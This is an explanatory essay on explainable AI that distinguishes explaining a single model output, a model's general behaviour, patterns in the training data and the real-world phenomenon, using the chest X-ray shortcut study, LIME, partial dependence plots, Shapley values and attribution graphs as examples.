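# What Should Be Explained About a Deep Learning Model: the Model, the Data or the Features It Learns

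## What can be the target when a deep learning model is explained?

Explainable AI (XAI) develops methods for explaining AI systems and their outputs. Many of these methods deal with deep learning models, which can contain millions or billions of adjustable numbers. Nobody can tell how a model will behave just by reading those numbers. A researcher who talks about "explaining the model" may want to explain one output, the model's general behaviour, a pattern hidden in the data, something inside the model that responds to such a pattern, or the part of the world the data came from. A single heatmap can seem to explain all five. Computer scientists and philosophers disagree about when an explanation of one supports a conclusion about another, and their disagreement is hard to follow without knowing how a deep learning model is made.

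### How a network is trained, and on what

A deep neural network is a function made by chaining simpler functions together. In the textbook account of *Feedforward Neural Networks*, each of the simpler functions is a layer and the number of layers is the depth, from which "deep" learning takes its name. In symbols,

f(x; θ) = fₙ( … f₂(f₁(x)) … ),

where x is the input, such as the brightness values of an image, and θ stands for all the adjustable numbers, or parameters. Each layer typically computes weighted sums of the numbers it receives and puts the results through a simple non-linear function. The numbers that come out of the intermediate layers are the network's activations.

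Training means choosing θ. The developers collect N examples, each an input xᵢ with a label yᵢ, and pick a loss L that is low when the prediction matches the label. An algorithm then nudges θ, over and over, in whatever direction lowers the average loss

(1/N) Σ L(yᵢ, f(xᵢ; θ)).

For a yes-or-no diagnosis, the usual loss is −log p when the label is "yes" and −log(1 − p) when it is "no", where p is the network's output, a score between 0 and 1. Developers also hold back some examples and measure the average loss on them after training, as lecture notes from the University of Cambridge describe. Nothing in this procedure refers to lungs or infections, so the network can learn any regularity in the examples that lowers the loss.

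Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained networks to find signs of pneumonia in chest X-rays. They started from DenseNet-121, an image network with 6,963,081 parameters already trained on everyday photographs, and shrank every scan to 224 by 224 pixels. Their 158,323 scans came from the Clinical Center of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a patient network in Indiana.

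Four possible targets of an explanation are easy to confuse. The model is the function f with its nearly seven million parameters fixed. The training data are a finite set of labeled scans. The data-generating process is everything that produced those scans and labels, including which patients got an X-ray, on what machine, how the hospital stored the image, and who or what assigned the label. At Mount Sinai, a text-processing program assigned the labels from radiologists' written reports, and a report that raised pneumonia as a possibility counted as positive. Most of the Mount Sinai scans came from portable machines, which staff use for inpatients too unstable to travel to the radiology department, whereas every Indiana patient was an outpatient. The phenomenon is pneumonia itself, an infection that exists whether or not anyone takes an X-ray. Zech and colleagues point out that a positive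 X-ray is necessary but not sufficient for the diagnosis, so even a network that predicted every label correctly would fall short of predicting the disease.

### Explanandum and explanans

Philosophers of science call the thing to be explained the explanandum and what someone cites to explain it the explanans. The usage goes back to a 1948 paper by Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation* notes that, for Hempel and Oppenheim, an explanandum could be a particular event, such as the bent look of a half-submerged oar on one occasion, or a general regularity, such as light's conformity to the law of refraction.

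Writers on AI have adopted the terms explanandum and explanans. In *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of ways to evaluate explanations, the explanandum might be a network's classification of one image, and the explanans a heatmap of the regions that mattered for it. Páez (2019), in *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, names two explananda: an output of a model and the workings of the model that generated it. Both concern the model, but other writers also count the data and the world as possible explananda. With those included, the X-ray network raises at least five why-questions.

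| Target | Why-question | What the answer must be true of |
|---|---|---|
| One output | Why did this scan get a score of 0.8? | The network's computation on this scan |
| General behaviour | Why does the network score some kinds of scan higher than others? | The network, over all the scans it may receive |
| A pattern in the data | Why can anyone separate the positive scans from the negative ones? | The collection of scans and labels, and the process behind it |
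| A learned feature | Why do these activations rise on some scans, and what do they do to the score? | The network's internal layers |
| The phenomenon | Why does this patient, or anyone, have pneumonia? | Patients and their lungs |

The third column can cause confusion because a heatmap does not show which row it belongs to. For example, "the lower left lung mattered" could describe the network's calculations or the location of the infection.

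### Three things called a feature

The word "feature" causes much of the confusion. In statistics and most machine learning, a feature is an input variable, such as a pixel value or a patient's age. A feature in this sense is an input feature.

People also use "feature" to mean a pattern in the data, such as a white patch in the lung or the small metal token that technicians place on a patient to mark left and right. Such a pattern is made up of many pixels, and it is in the scans whether or not anyone trains a network on them.

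Researchers who study the insides of networks mean something else again, a learned feature, which is a pattern that a trained network responds to. They often identify it with a direction in the space of activations. The idea is that the activations a(x) of a layer are roughly a sum,

a(x) ≈ c₁(x)φ₁ + c₂(x)φ₂ + … ,

in which each φ is a fixed direction and each c(x) measures how strongly the matching pattern is present in the input x. *Putting a Face to Forgetting* (2026) reserves "feature" for the pattern that the layer encodes, and calls φ the feature vector and c(x) the feature activation. Others are less strict. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, found "feature" in use for a single neuron, for a direction, for an element in the dictionary of a sparse autoencoder (a second network trained to rewrite activations as a combination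 of a few learned features) and for a node in a circuit. In a neighbouring field, causal representation learning, the corresponding objects are hidden factors that generate the data in the first place, which moves them out of the network altogether.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) defines a feature as a geometric structure in activation space whose activation both predicts a concept and is causally relevant to it. It adds that such a structure may be only one of several ways in which the network represents the concept. So "the network has a pneumonia feature" could refer to a direction found in layer 40 or to a visible sign of disease in the scans, and only the second would interest a doctor.

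### How the answers come apart

Zech and colleagues measured performance by AUC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen positive scan gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. A network trained on the NIH and Mount Sinai scans together reached 0.931 on new scans from those two hospitals, but only 0.815 on the Indiana scans, which were not used in training.

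The data explain much of the high score. At Mount Sinai, 34.2% of the scans carried the pneumonia label, compared with 1.2% at the NIH. A rule that ranks every Mount Sinai scan above every NIH scan, without looking at the images, therefore achieves an AUC of 0.861. The test set has 8,388 Mount Sinai scans and 22,062 NIH scans, so at those rates about 92% of the positive scans are from Mount Sinai and about 80% of the negative ones are from the NIH. For a rule with only two scores, the AUC is the average of these two shares, or 0.86. This explanation is about the collection of scans and would hold even if nobody had trained a network.

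A network can exploit this only if it can identify the hospital from the image. Zech and colleagues trained a further network to do so, and it was right for 99.95% of the NIH test scans and 99.98% of those from Mount Sinai. The metal tokens gave strong clues, since hospitals use them differently, but the network did not need them. In a sample of 100 NIH scans, each divided into 49 regions, an average of about 36 regions per scan were each sufficient to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty.

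The identification result shows that the scans contained information about their hospital, but not that the pneumonia network used it, because the result comes from a different network with a different task. Better evidence that the pneumonia network scored scans by hospital comes from looking at each hospital separately, where knowing the hospital doesn't help. There the jointly trained network's AUC fell to 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at the NIH.

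The best evidence is an experiment by Zech and colleagues. They drew five sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. In every set 5% of patients had pneumonia, but the split of those cases between the hospitals varied. When both hospitals had the same rate, the trained network scored 0.739 on patients from the two hospitals and 0.732 on patients from Indiana. When the rate was 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at the NIH, the scores were 0.899 and 0.641. Because the experiment changed the training data and measured the effect on the trained networks, it is causal evidence about their general behaviour. The better the hospital predicted the label, the more the networks relied on it.

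None of that explains why one particular scan got 0.8. The score might have come mostly from the texture that Mount Sinai's equipment leaves on an image, or mostly from a patch of fluid in the lung, and the main source could differ between two scans with the same score. Zech and colleagues also examined learned features by analysing the activations at a narrow layer of the network, and found that the hospital accounted for more of the variation among images than pneumonia did. This shows what the activations vary with, but researchers would have to change the activations to find out whether the part that varies with the hospital raises or lowers the pneumonia score.

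The disease is even further removed from an explanation of the network, since being scanned at Mount Sinai does not cause pneumonia. Zech and colleagues offer two possible reasons why the label was so common there, sicker patients and more liberal labelling, but both belong to the data-generating process. A complete and faithful account of the network could correctly describe how it uses the hospital to make predictions, yet contain nothing new about pneumonia for a lung specialist.

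Testing at an outside hospital helps, but has limits. The Indiana set contained only 39 positive scans, which left wide margins of error, and networks trained at a single hospital did not do significantly worse there than at their own. A network can also pass such a test while relying on something other than the disease. Zech and colleagues give the example of pneumothorax (collapsed lung), which doctors treat with a chest drain. Drains appear on X-rays at every hospital, so a network that detects them may do well in outside tests but miss emergency room patients who have not yet had one put in.

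These results, now eight years old, concern a design that newer systems have replaced, but the problem persists. *What Do Medical Vision-Language Models Learn in Radiology?* (2026) still describes transfer between hospitals as difficult because models can exploit such shortcuts. In *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*, Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026) examined a model trained on both X-rays and medical text. They attached 17 simple classifiers, known as linear probes, to its successive layers and found signs of reliance on drains in the later ones. Their evidence is weaker than that of the 2018 experiment. The AUC was 0.840 with drains and 0.812 without, and three of the five "no drain" images they checked by eye showed a drain.

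Attempts to repair models have also shown a gap between the features a model learns and how it behaves. *Feature-level Site Leakage Reduction for Cross-Hospital Chest X-ray Transfer via Self-Supervised Learning* (2026) trained a pneumonia model so that its activations would reveal less about which hospital an X-ray came from, and probes confirmed that they did. Performance at a new hospital improved only in some cases, as one would expect if activations can contain information that the model's score doesn't depend on.

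### Naming the target

In *Dear XAI Community, We Need to Talk!*, Freiesleben and König (2023) blame much of the field's confusion on researchers who don't state their explanandum, the thing being explained. They ask researchers to choose one of three targets: the model's prediction, the true outcome it is meant to predict, or some intermediate element of the model. Researchers should also specify the explanans, the thing that does the explaining, which could be the inputs, all or part of the dataset, or something inside the model. Finally, they should say how the two are connected. The connection may be only an association or, preferably, a causal relationship, which is harder to establish. These choices should depend on the explanation's purpose. For example, someone debugging the X-ray network wants to explain its prediction, while someone studying pneumonia wants to explain the true outcome.

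The demand is sound, and the X-ray case suggests making it stricter. "The true outcome" can mean the label in the file or the infection in the patient, and at Mount Sinai these differed whenever a radiologist mentioned pneumonia only as a possibility. "The prediction" can mean one score or all of the model's scores.

There is also a practical reason to require a stated target, which *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (2026) gives in a different setting, the use of language models to explain human choices. Without a stated target, nobody can tell which evidence would count against the explanation. If changing the hospital's traces in the image doesn't change the scores, the claim that the network relies on the hospital fails. Testing whether the hospital predicts the label doesn't require the network at all, only a count of the labels from each hospital.

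*Definitions, methods, and applications in interpretable machine learning* (Murdoch, Singh and colleagues, 2019) defines the field more broadly, as the extraction of relevant knowledge from a model about relationships "either contained in data or learned by the model". The definition in its preprint, *Interpretable machine learning* (2019), mentioned only relationships contained in data. The wider definition allows for Zachary Lipton's argument that an interpretation can inform us about data without showing how the model works, and it covers both sides of the philosopher Florian Boge's distinction between explaining the machine and explaining the world.

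Murdoch and colleagues distinguish the relationships in the data from those the model has learned, and they describe two ways an interpretation can go wrong. The model may fit the relationships in the data badly, which is a failure of predictive accuracy, or the interpretation may misdescribe what the model has learned, which is a failure of descriptive accuracy. Someone who wants to learn about the data from the model needs both accuracies to be high. They add that the test data must resemble the population of interest, and give the example of a model evaluated on patients from one hospital and then used on others. By that standard, the jointly trained X-ray network was a poor guide to pneumonia in general despite its excellent score of 0.931, and an accurate description of the network would not have changed that.

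Opinions differ on how far to rely on the data half of the definition. *Connecting Algorithmic Fairness to Quality Dimensions in Machine Learning in Official Statistics* (2024), written for people who produce government statistics, ranks the targets by how well current methods reach them. The trained model comes first, the training data a distant second, and the data-generating process and the world well behind that, all seen through what the paper calls the "narrow, often distorting lens" of the model. That ranking is about right for the X-ray network. Zech and colleagues learned why the label was so common at Mount Sinai because they knew how the hospital selected its patients and labelled their scans. They had to look through the scans themselves to notice that its emergency department stored images with the colours inverted.

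## Should one output be explained, or the model's behaviour as a whole?

Someone who wants to explain only the model, and not the data or the disease, still has to choose between explaining one output, such as the score for a single X-ray, and explaining how the model behaves in general.

Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues (2018), in *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models*, gave the choice a formal statement. They start with a black box predictor b, which takes a record x and returns a prediction b(x), and a dataset D. They then define three problems:

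- Outcome explanation: find a comprehensible predictor that mimics b locally, and derive from it an explanation e of the prediction for one record x. The explanation might be a single path through a decision tree.
- Model explanation: find a comprehensible predictor that mimics b as a whole, and derive from it a set of explanations E that covers the logic of b. The set might be an entire decision tree or a list of rules.
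- Inspection: turn b and D into a representation, usually a plot, of some property of b's behaviour, such as how its predictions vary with one input feature. This requires no substitute predictor.

The usual terms are now "local explainers" for methods that explain a single outcome and "global explainers" for methods that explain a whole model, as in *Benchmarking and Survey of Explanation Methods for Black Box Models* (2021).

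Guidotti and colleagues judge a substitute by its fidelity, which they compute like accuracy but with b's predictions in place of the true labels. Fidelity depends on the records in D. A set of rules that reproduced the X-ray network's scores on scans from Mount Sinai and the NIH might fail on scans from Indiana, so a "global" explanation in practice covers only the records someone supplied.

### LIME: a simple model fitted around one case

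The best-known local explainer is LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations), which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016). It needs only the outputs of the model f, not access to its insides, and works in four steps:

1. Divide the input x into parts that a person can recognise, such as the words of a text or patches of an image.
2. Make many altered copies by switching off randomly chosen parts, for instance by deleting words or greying out patches. Each copy has a short description z′, a list of ones and zeros for the parts present and absent, and a full version z that the model can process. Record the output f(z).
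3. Weight each copy by its closeness to the original, πₓ(z) = exp(−D(x, z)²/σ²), where D is a distance and σ sets how fast the weight falls off.
4. Fit a simple model g, usually a weighted sum of at most K parts, to the recorded outputs, so that the closest copies count most.

In symbols, the explanation of x is the g that minimises

L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g), with L = Σ πₓ(z) (f(z) − g(z′))².

L measures how badly g imitates f near x, and Ω penalises complexity. In the standard version, Ω is zero if g uses at most K parts and infinite otherwise. Solving this exactly is impractical, so LIME picks the K parts with a standard selection technique and then fits their weights by least squares.

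Ribeiro and colleagues applied LIME to a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into those about atheism and those about Christianity. The classifier was right on 94% of held-out posts. LIME's explanation of its prediction for one post gave weight to "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with religion. The training data showed why such words helped. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class.

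"Why Should I Trust You?", the paper that introduced LIME, reports a test of whether people could draw a general conclusion from a few local explanations. The researchers deliberately trained a bad classifier on 20 photos of wolves and huskies, with snow behind every wolf and no husky. They then showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had studied machine learning. Before seeing LIME's explanations, ten students trusted the classifier and 12 mentioned snow as a possible cue. Afterwards, three trusted it and 25 mentioned snow. The students could generalise from so few examples because the classifier used snow in the same way in every picture, but nobody can assume that a large network uses a feature so consistently.

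Ribeiro and colleagues warn that an explanation can be faithful near one case and wrong elsewhere. It can also fail near the case itself, if the model is too irregular there for a weighted sum to approximate, or if the parts of the input used in the explanation can't express what matters. For example, no list of image patches can explain why a model labels sepia photographs "retro". Freiesleben and König add that LIME tests the model on altered inputs unlike anything it was trained on, and its outputs on these are poor evidence of how it treats ordinary inputs.

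### Partial dependence plots

Guidotti and colleagues give partial dependence plots as an example of inspection. To draw one for the input feature x₁, choose a value v, set x₁ to v in every record, leave the other features alone, run the model on all the altered records and average the outputs:

PD₁(v) = (1/N) Σ f(v, rᵢ),

where rᵢ stands for the other features of record i. Repeating this for many values of v gives a curve. With a model that predicts the risk of death, for example, one could set everybody's blood pressure to 120 and note the average predicted risk, then do the same at 130, 140 and so on.

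The curve shows an average, and it may not match how the predicted risk changes for any one person. Freiesleben and König say that such plots may "zoom out too far", which can hide a model's bad behaviour in particular cases.

### When the two targets disagree

Even a model with two inputs can show how much the answers can differ. Let f = x₁x₂, and suppose x₂ is +1 in half the records and −1 in the other half, independently of x₁. For example, x₁ could be the dose of a drug, and x₂ a gene that determines whether the drug raises or lowers blood pressure.

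For a record with x₂ = +1, the output is simply x₁, so a local explanation gives x₁ a slope of +1. For a record with x₂ = −1 the output is −x₁ and the slope is −1. The partial dependence curve averages the two:

PD₁(v) = ½ · v + ½ · (−v) = 0.

It is flat at every dose, although the dose changes the prediction for every patient.

Both results are correct. The flat curve is useful for choosing one dose for the whole population, since a higher dose doesn't change the average prediction. A doctor with one patient needs the slope. Mistakes come from applying either result to a different target, by concluding from the curve that the dose doesn't affect the model's predictions, or from one patient's slope that the model always predicts higher blood pressure at higher doses. The effect of x₁ depends on x₂, and neither the curve nor any single slope shows this. Ribeiro and colleagues note that an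 explanation faithful to the whole model would also be faithful locally. The partial dependence curve is consistent with their point because it summarises the model's behaviour without fully reproducing it.

The curve also depends on which records are in the dataset. If 90% of them had x₂ = +1, its slope would be 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, even though f and its local slopes would not change.

Even LIME can shift from explaining one output to describing the model's overall behaviour, depending on the kernel width σ. Suppose that a LIME-style fit keeps x₁ and x₂ as numbers, samples both values of x₂ equally often and uses Euclidean distance. For a record with x₂ = +1, copies with x₂ = −1 are two units away along x₂, so their relative weight is w = exp(−4/σ²). The fitted slope for x₁ is then (1 − w)/(1 + w). With σ = 1 this is 0.96, close to the true local slope, but with σ = 4 it is 0.12, and as σ grows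 it approaches the zero slope of the partial dependence curve. The choice of σ therefore determines how local the explanation is, and a reader who sees only the finished explanation may not know which value was used.

### Building a global account from local ones

Users don't have time to read an explanation of every output, so Ribeiro and colleagues show them a few selected cases. They first explain many cases and give each part j of the input an importance of √(Σᵢ |Wᵢⱼ|), where Wᵢⱼ is its weight in the explanation of case i. They then select cases one at a time, each time choosing the one whose explanation adds the most importance not yet covered.

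To test the procedure, they asked people without training in machine learning to choose between two newsgroup classifiers, with 100 people in each version of the test. One classifier was right on 94.0% of newsgroup posts but only 57.3% of new web pages about religion. The other, trained after many misleading words had been removed, was right on 88.6% of the posts and 69.0% of the web pages. Anyone judging by the newsgroup scores alone would have picked the first, which did worse on the web pages. Most people who saw explanations of six posts picked the second, and they did better when the procedure had chosen the posts than when the posts were chosen at random.

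However, the procedure uses absolute weights, so it ignores direction. In the x₁x₂ example, one record is normally enough to cover both inputs. A second record with the opposite slope would add nothing to the coverage, so the user might never see it.

Averaging is the more common way to combine local results. In *Explainable AI for Trees*, Lundberg, Erion and colleagues (2019) worked with ensembles of decision trees rather than deep networks, but summarising local results raises the same difficulties in both. They computed Shapley values, which use a rule from game theory to divide each output among the input features. One of their models predicted the risk of death for 14,407 Americans from 79 features such as age, sex and blood pressure.

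The usual summary is a bar chart of the average size of each feature's attributions, ignoring signs. In the x₁x₂ example, the signed slopes average 0 and their sizes average 1, so dropping the signs shows that x₁ matters, though not when or in which direction. Lundberg and colleagues object that the average size also mixes up how large an effect is with how common it is. A dangerous but rare test result can rank below a harmless but common one. They plotted a dot for every person instead, and found that many medical measurements had little effect on most people's predicted risk but a very large effect on a few people's. These rare effects always raised the risk, which they took to mean that there are many ways to die unusually early but few to live unusually long.

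The dots also showed a milder form of the x₁x₂ problem. Among the many people with a blood pressure of 180, that reading raised the predicted risk more for the young than for the old. This difference is visible only across many people, because a single score for blood pressure combines the feature's own effect with its interactions. Lundberg and colleagues separated the two by also computing scores for pairs of features.

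In another test, they simulated the use of a model that predicted how long surgical procedures would take, and partway through they swapped the labels of operating rooms 6 and 13. The model's overall average error did not reveal the swap. But when they divided the error for each procedure among the input features and plotted room 6's share over time, the plot clearly showed when the swap began.

Averages work even worse on images, because the same pixel shows different things in different pictures. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) describes a network that recognises ships. Its heatmaps highlight the wheelhouse of one ship, the sails of another and the bow of a third, while the average heatmap highlights the middle of the picture.

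They grouped the heatmaps instead. For each picture in a class, they computed a heatmap by layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the output back through the model and divides it among the pixels, so that the pixels' scores add up to the output. They shrank the heatmaps to a uniform size and applied spectral clustering, which groups items by similarity. The calculation also yields a series of numbers in which a large jump suggests well-separated groups, and a person then examines those groups.

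The horse pictures in a collection of 9,963 photographs fell into four groups. In one group, the heatmaps highlighted the horse and rider, and in another, the hurdles and other surroundings of horse riding. In the other two, they highlighted a source tag, which is a line of text in the corner of about a fifth of the horse pictures. Cutting out the tag greatly lowered the classifier's "horse" score, and pasting it onto a photo of a Ferrari changed the answer from "car" to "horse".

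The classifier that relied on the tag used Fisher vectors, an older technique, rather than a deep network. Removing the tag barely affected a deep network trained on the same photographs. But clustering showed that the deep network recognised some aeroplanes by the padding added to make pictures square, which for aeroplanes was mostly plain blue. Lapuschkin and colleagues had missed this flaw when they looked through heatmaps from all 20 classes by eye.

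Clustering preserves differences that an average would erase, but it groups heatmaps by which regions they highlight. The source tag therefore produced two groups, one for upright pictures and one for wide ones, although most people would call this a single strategy. Two strategies that used the same region in different ways could also end up in one group. The strongest evidence about the horse classifier came from editing the pictures, and the clusters helped identify which edits to try.

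### One prompt at a time: attribution graphs

A language model's inputs are prompts, and there are too many to list. In March 2025, researchers at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), which presents a method for explaining a model's output on one prompt at a time. The method starts by training a second network, a relative of the sparse autoencoder, to imitate part of each layer using learned features, only a few of which are active at once. Replacing those parts with the second network produces a "replacement model". For the small model they tested, the best replacement predicted the same next word as the original on only half of a varied set of prompts.

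To get closer, they tailor the replacement to a single prompt. They add error terms that make up the difference between the two models, and they freeze the attention patterns, which determine how information moves between words, at the values they had on that prompt. The outputs now match exactly, and the direct effect of one learned feature s on another, t, is simply its activation times a fixed weight:

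A(s→t) = a(s) · w(s→t).

An attribution graph shows the learned features as nodes and these effects as arrows, leaving out the weak ones. Ameisen and colleagues compare the tailored model to a Taylor approximation, which agrees with a function at one point but can differ from it elsewhere. LIME makes the same trade-off, but builds its simple model from parts of the input rather than the network's internal activations.

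Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from 2024. Given "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the model answered "Austin". In the graph, features for Dallas led to features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to activate features that promote the word "Austin". The graph also had a direct path from Dallas to Austin. To check the longer path in the original model, the researchers suppressed the Texas features and activated California features taken from a similar prompt about Oakland, which changed the answer to "Sacramento".

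They report that the graphs gave them "satisfying insight" for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They chose the published examples from these successes, and they say even those capture only a small fraction of what happens in the model. They describe the examples as existence proofs. The Dallas graph is therefore good evidence that the model took an intermediate step through Texas on that prompt, but much weaker evidence about how it answers geography questions in general.

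A global account would need connections between features that hold for every prompt. The replacement model has such connections in its fixed weights, but Ameisen and colleagues found most of them hard to understand. With millions of features, many pairs have a large weight between them but are never active together, so the weight has no effect. Multiplying each weight by a measure of how often the two features occur together filters out these pairs, but it makes the account depend on an average over data again and misses cases where one feature keeps another switched off. Some connections also run through attention patterns, which change from prompt to prompt and which the method does not explain. The features can also be too specific. On twelve prompts that the model completed with "during", no single feature was active on all twelve.

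They had more success with addition. They took all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and kept only the features that were active on at least ten of them. Most of the remaining connections made sense. For example, features for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 fed into features for results ending in 5. This is a global explanation in the sense of Guidotti and colleagues, but it covers a domain small enough to list in full.

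Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) opened the method to outside researchers two months later, and work from 2026 has made the graphs less laborious to use and somewhat more complete. In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) had a language model group related features, which is slow to do by hand. On questions like the one about Dallas, the model recovered the intermediate step for 97 of 100 prompts, and they then annotated 1,000 graphs automatically. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) reports a replacement score of 0.617 for its best design, which means that about 62% of the influence on the output can be traced through learned features back to the prompt. The rest originates in error terms that nobody can interpret.

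Each graph explains one output, and researchers disagree about whether many such explanations add up to one mechanism. Researchers often look for the circuit behind a task by averaging attribution scores over a set of prompts. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) points out that this assumes, without testing, that the model handles every prompt in the same way. Franco (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, found that the assumption fails for the task of completing sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to". Circuits for single prompts fell into distinct clusters, and the same network components received different signals in different clusters.

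*How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) gives more reason for optimism. It used graphs to study how models encode concepts such as toxicity, and found that graphs for different prompts varied at the periphery but shared a core of features, which appeared 6 to 21 times more often than a randomly chosen feature. A randomly chosen feature is a weak baseline, however, and shared features do not guarantee a shared mechanism. In the x₁x₂ example, every local explanation involves the same two inputs, yet half contradict the other half about the effect of x₁. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026), which traces circuits through pieces of a model's parameters instead of its activations, also warns that a connection's strength on one prompt may not represent its strength in general. To measure its strength globally, researchers would first have to understand how the pieces interact non-linearly.

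### General does not mean true of the world

It is tempting to think that the more general an explanation of a model is, the closer it comes to the phenomenon. But the choice between one case and the general pattern is independent of the choice between the model and the world. The model that predicts the risk of death raises a question for each combination:

| | The model | The world |
|---|---|---|
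| One case | Why did the model give this woman a high risk? | Why did this woman die at 58? |
| In general | How does the predicted risk change with blood pressure? | How does blood pressure affect how long people live? |

"Pictures with a source tag tend to be classified as horses" is a general truth about Lapuschkin and colleagues' classifier, not about horses. Lundberg and colleagues demonstrate this more clearly because they knew the right answer in advance. They simulated an outcome that depended only on age and body mass index, then trained a linear model to predict it from the full set of health measurements. A linear model's weights are a global explanation of it, since they are the same for every person and anyone can read them. When the true relationship was even moderately curved, the model put weight on measurements that had played no part in producing the outcome. The weights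 still described the model perfectly, but they did not correctly identify the outcome's causes.

Lundberg and colleagues are therefore careful when they draw conclusions about the world from their model. In their mortality model, the difference in predicted risk between men and women was largest at age 60. They suggest heart disease among men as a plausible explanation and cite earlier medical research in support.

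## Can an interpretation inform us about the data without showing how the model works?

Zachary Lipton (2016) pointed out in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* that an interpretation can be useful because it tells people something about the data, even if it doesn't show how the model works. Researchers, however, usually judge an explanation method such as LIME by how closely its explanations match the model.

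Lipton began by complaining that many papers called their models interpretable but few defined the term, and that together they used it for several different ideas. *Deep learning interpretability in neuroimaging*, a survey of brain-imaging research, reports that AI still has no formal definition of "interpretability" or "explainability".

### Transparency and post-hoc interpretation

Lipton divided the ideas into two groups. Transparency concerns how the model works, and it comes in three forms:

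- Simulatability: a person could take the input and the parameters and work through every calculation in a reasonable time. Lipton thought most people could do this for a linear model with 20 parameters, but not for one with a thousand.
- Decomposability: each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive meaning. A branch of a decision tree might stand for "all patients with diastolic blood pressure over 150".
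- Algorithmic transparency: people understand the training procedure, for example well enough to prove that it will arrive at a single solution. Such proofs exist for linear models but not for deep networks.

Neither the X-ray network, with its seven million parameters, nor a linear model with thousands of inputs is simulatable. Even a small linear model can be confusing. In a model of flu risk, the weight on vaccination can be positive or negative, depending on whether the inputs also include signs of old age, infancy or a weak immune system. Lipton therefore rejected the common claim that linear models are always more interpretable than deep networks.

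Post-hoc interpretation concerns what else people can learn from a trained model. The 2018 version of *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, in *Communications of the ACM*, describes four forms. A second model can put explanations into words. A visualisation can display what a network has learned, for instance by plotting its activations in two dimensions. A local explanation shows what one output depends on. LIME produces such explanations, as do saliency maps, which colour each pixel according to how much a small change in it would affect the output. An explanation by example presents other cases that the model treats as similar.

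### The argument from informativeness

The 2018 version gives five reasons for wanting an interpretation: trust, causality, transferability to new conditions, informativeness, and fair and ethical decision-making. Informativeness is the hope of getting more out of a model than its predictions. In steps, the argument is:

1. The purpose of a model may be to help people understand data or make a decision, and not just to predict labels.
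2. An interpretation can serve that purpose without describing how the model computes its outputs.
3. Therefore, insight into the mechanism is not necessary for a useful interpretation.

In the 2016 version of the first step, Lipton wrote that the real goal is sometimes "to explore the data". The 2018 version makes a stronger claim by changing this to "explore the underlying structure of the data". A list of unusual records would count as exploring the data, but "structure" suggests groups or relationships that would also appear in new records. Both versions describe the labels in such cases as "weak supervision", meaning they guide the training but are not what the researcher wants to know about.

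The conclusion leaves open whether knowing the mechanism would also help, and it doesn't imply that every post-hoc interpretation is informative. Few people would dispute the first step, so the argument depends on the second, which Lipton supports with an example and a comparison.

The example is a diagnosis model that helps a doctor by pointing to similar cases. Somebody runs the new patient's scan x through the network and records the activations h(x) of a hidden layer. They do the same for every past scan xᵢ, and then pick out the few scans with the smallest distances

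‖h(x) − h(xᵢ)‖.

The doctor gets the records and outcomes of a few past patients, and doesn't need to know what any number in h represents. Researchers have used the same technique on word2vec, a model trained to predict which words occur near each other. They listed a word's nearest neighbours to find out which relationships between words the model had learned, and had little interest in the predictions themselves.

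Interpretations of a model can be compared to the explanations people give. Nobody can follow the calculations in a doctor's brain, and for all anyone knows, people make decisions by one process and explain them by another. Yet doctors often usefully support a treatment plan by citing earlier cases, which shows that an explanation can be helpful even when its source is opaque. Citing cases helps because colleagues can look them up and judge for themselves. They would learn much less from a doctor who said only "it looked serious to me", though that doctor's thinking would be equally opaque.

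Dodge (2022), in *Position: The Case Against Case-Based Explanation*, argues that similar cases are a sound explanation only of a model that decides by looking up similar cases, which few models do. In an earlier study of predictions about reoffending, Dodge and colleagues generated explanations such as "The training set contained 10 individuals identical to Iliana; 6 of them reoffended". For 16% of the people in the test data, fewer than half of the identical individuals had the outcome that the model predicted, so the explanation contradicted the prediction.

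That is a serious fault if the aim is to explain the prediction. If the aim is to explain the data, the contradiction is useful because it shows a judge that most people with the same recorded features did not do what the model predicts. Another of Dodge's objections applies in both cases. In one user study, examples persuaded people to follow a system's advice even when it was wrong.

### What has to be true for the data to show through

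An interpretation that does not show how the model works can be true of the data, but only if the model predicts well on new data, the interpretation depends on what the model learned, and the interpretation method did not create the pattern itself.

Murdoch and colleagues argued that a model that fits the data badly is a poor guide to the data, so good predictions matter. They also asked for stability, and would not trust interpretations of a model that changes dramatically when trained on slightly less data.

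People can misread the data even when a model predicts well. The X-ray network that learned from two hospitals predicted labels very well on new scans from both, but the hospital accounted for more of the variation in its activations than pneumonia did. A search for similar scans would probably have returned scans from the same hospital, and a doctor would likely mistake this real pattern in the collection for a fact about the disease. Lipton mentions a model that gave pneumonia patients a lower risk of death if they also had asthma. Patients with asthma did die less often in the records, because hospitals treated them more aggressively. Anyone who inferred that asthma is protective would have drawn a dangerous conclusion from a true fact about the data.

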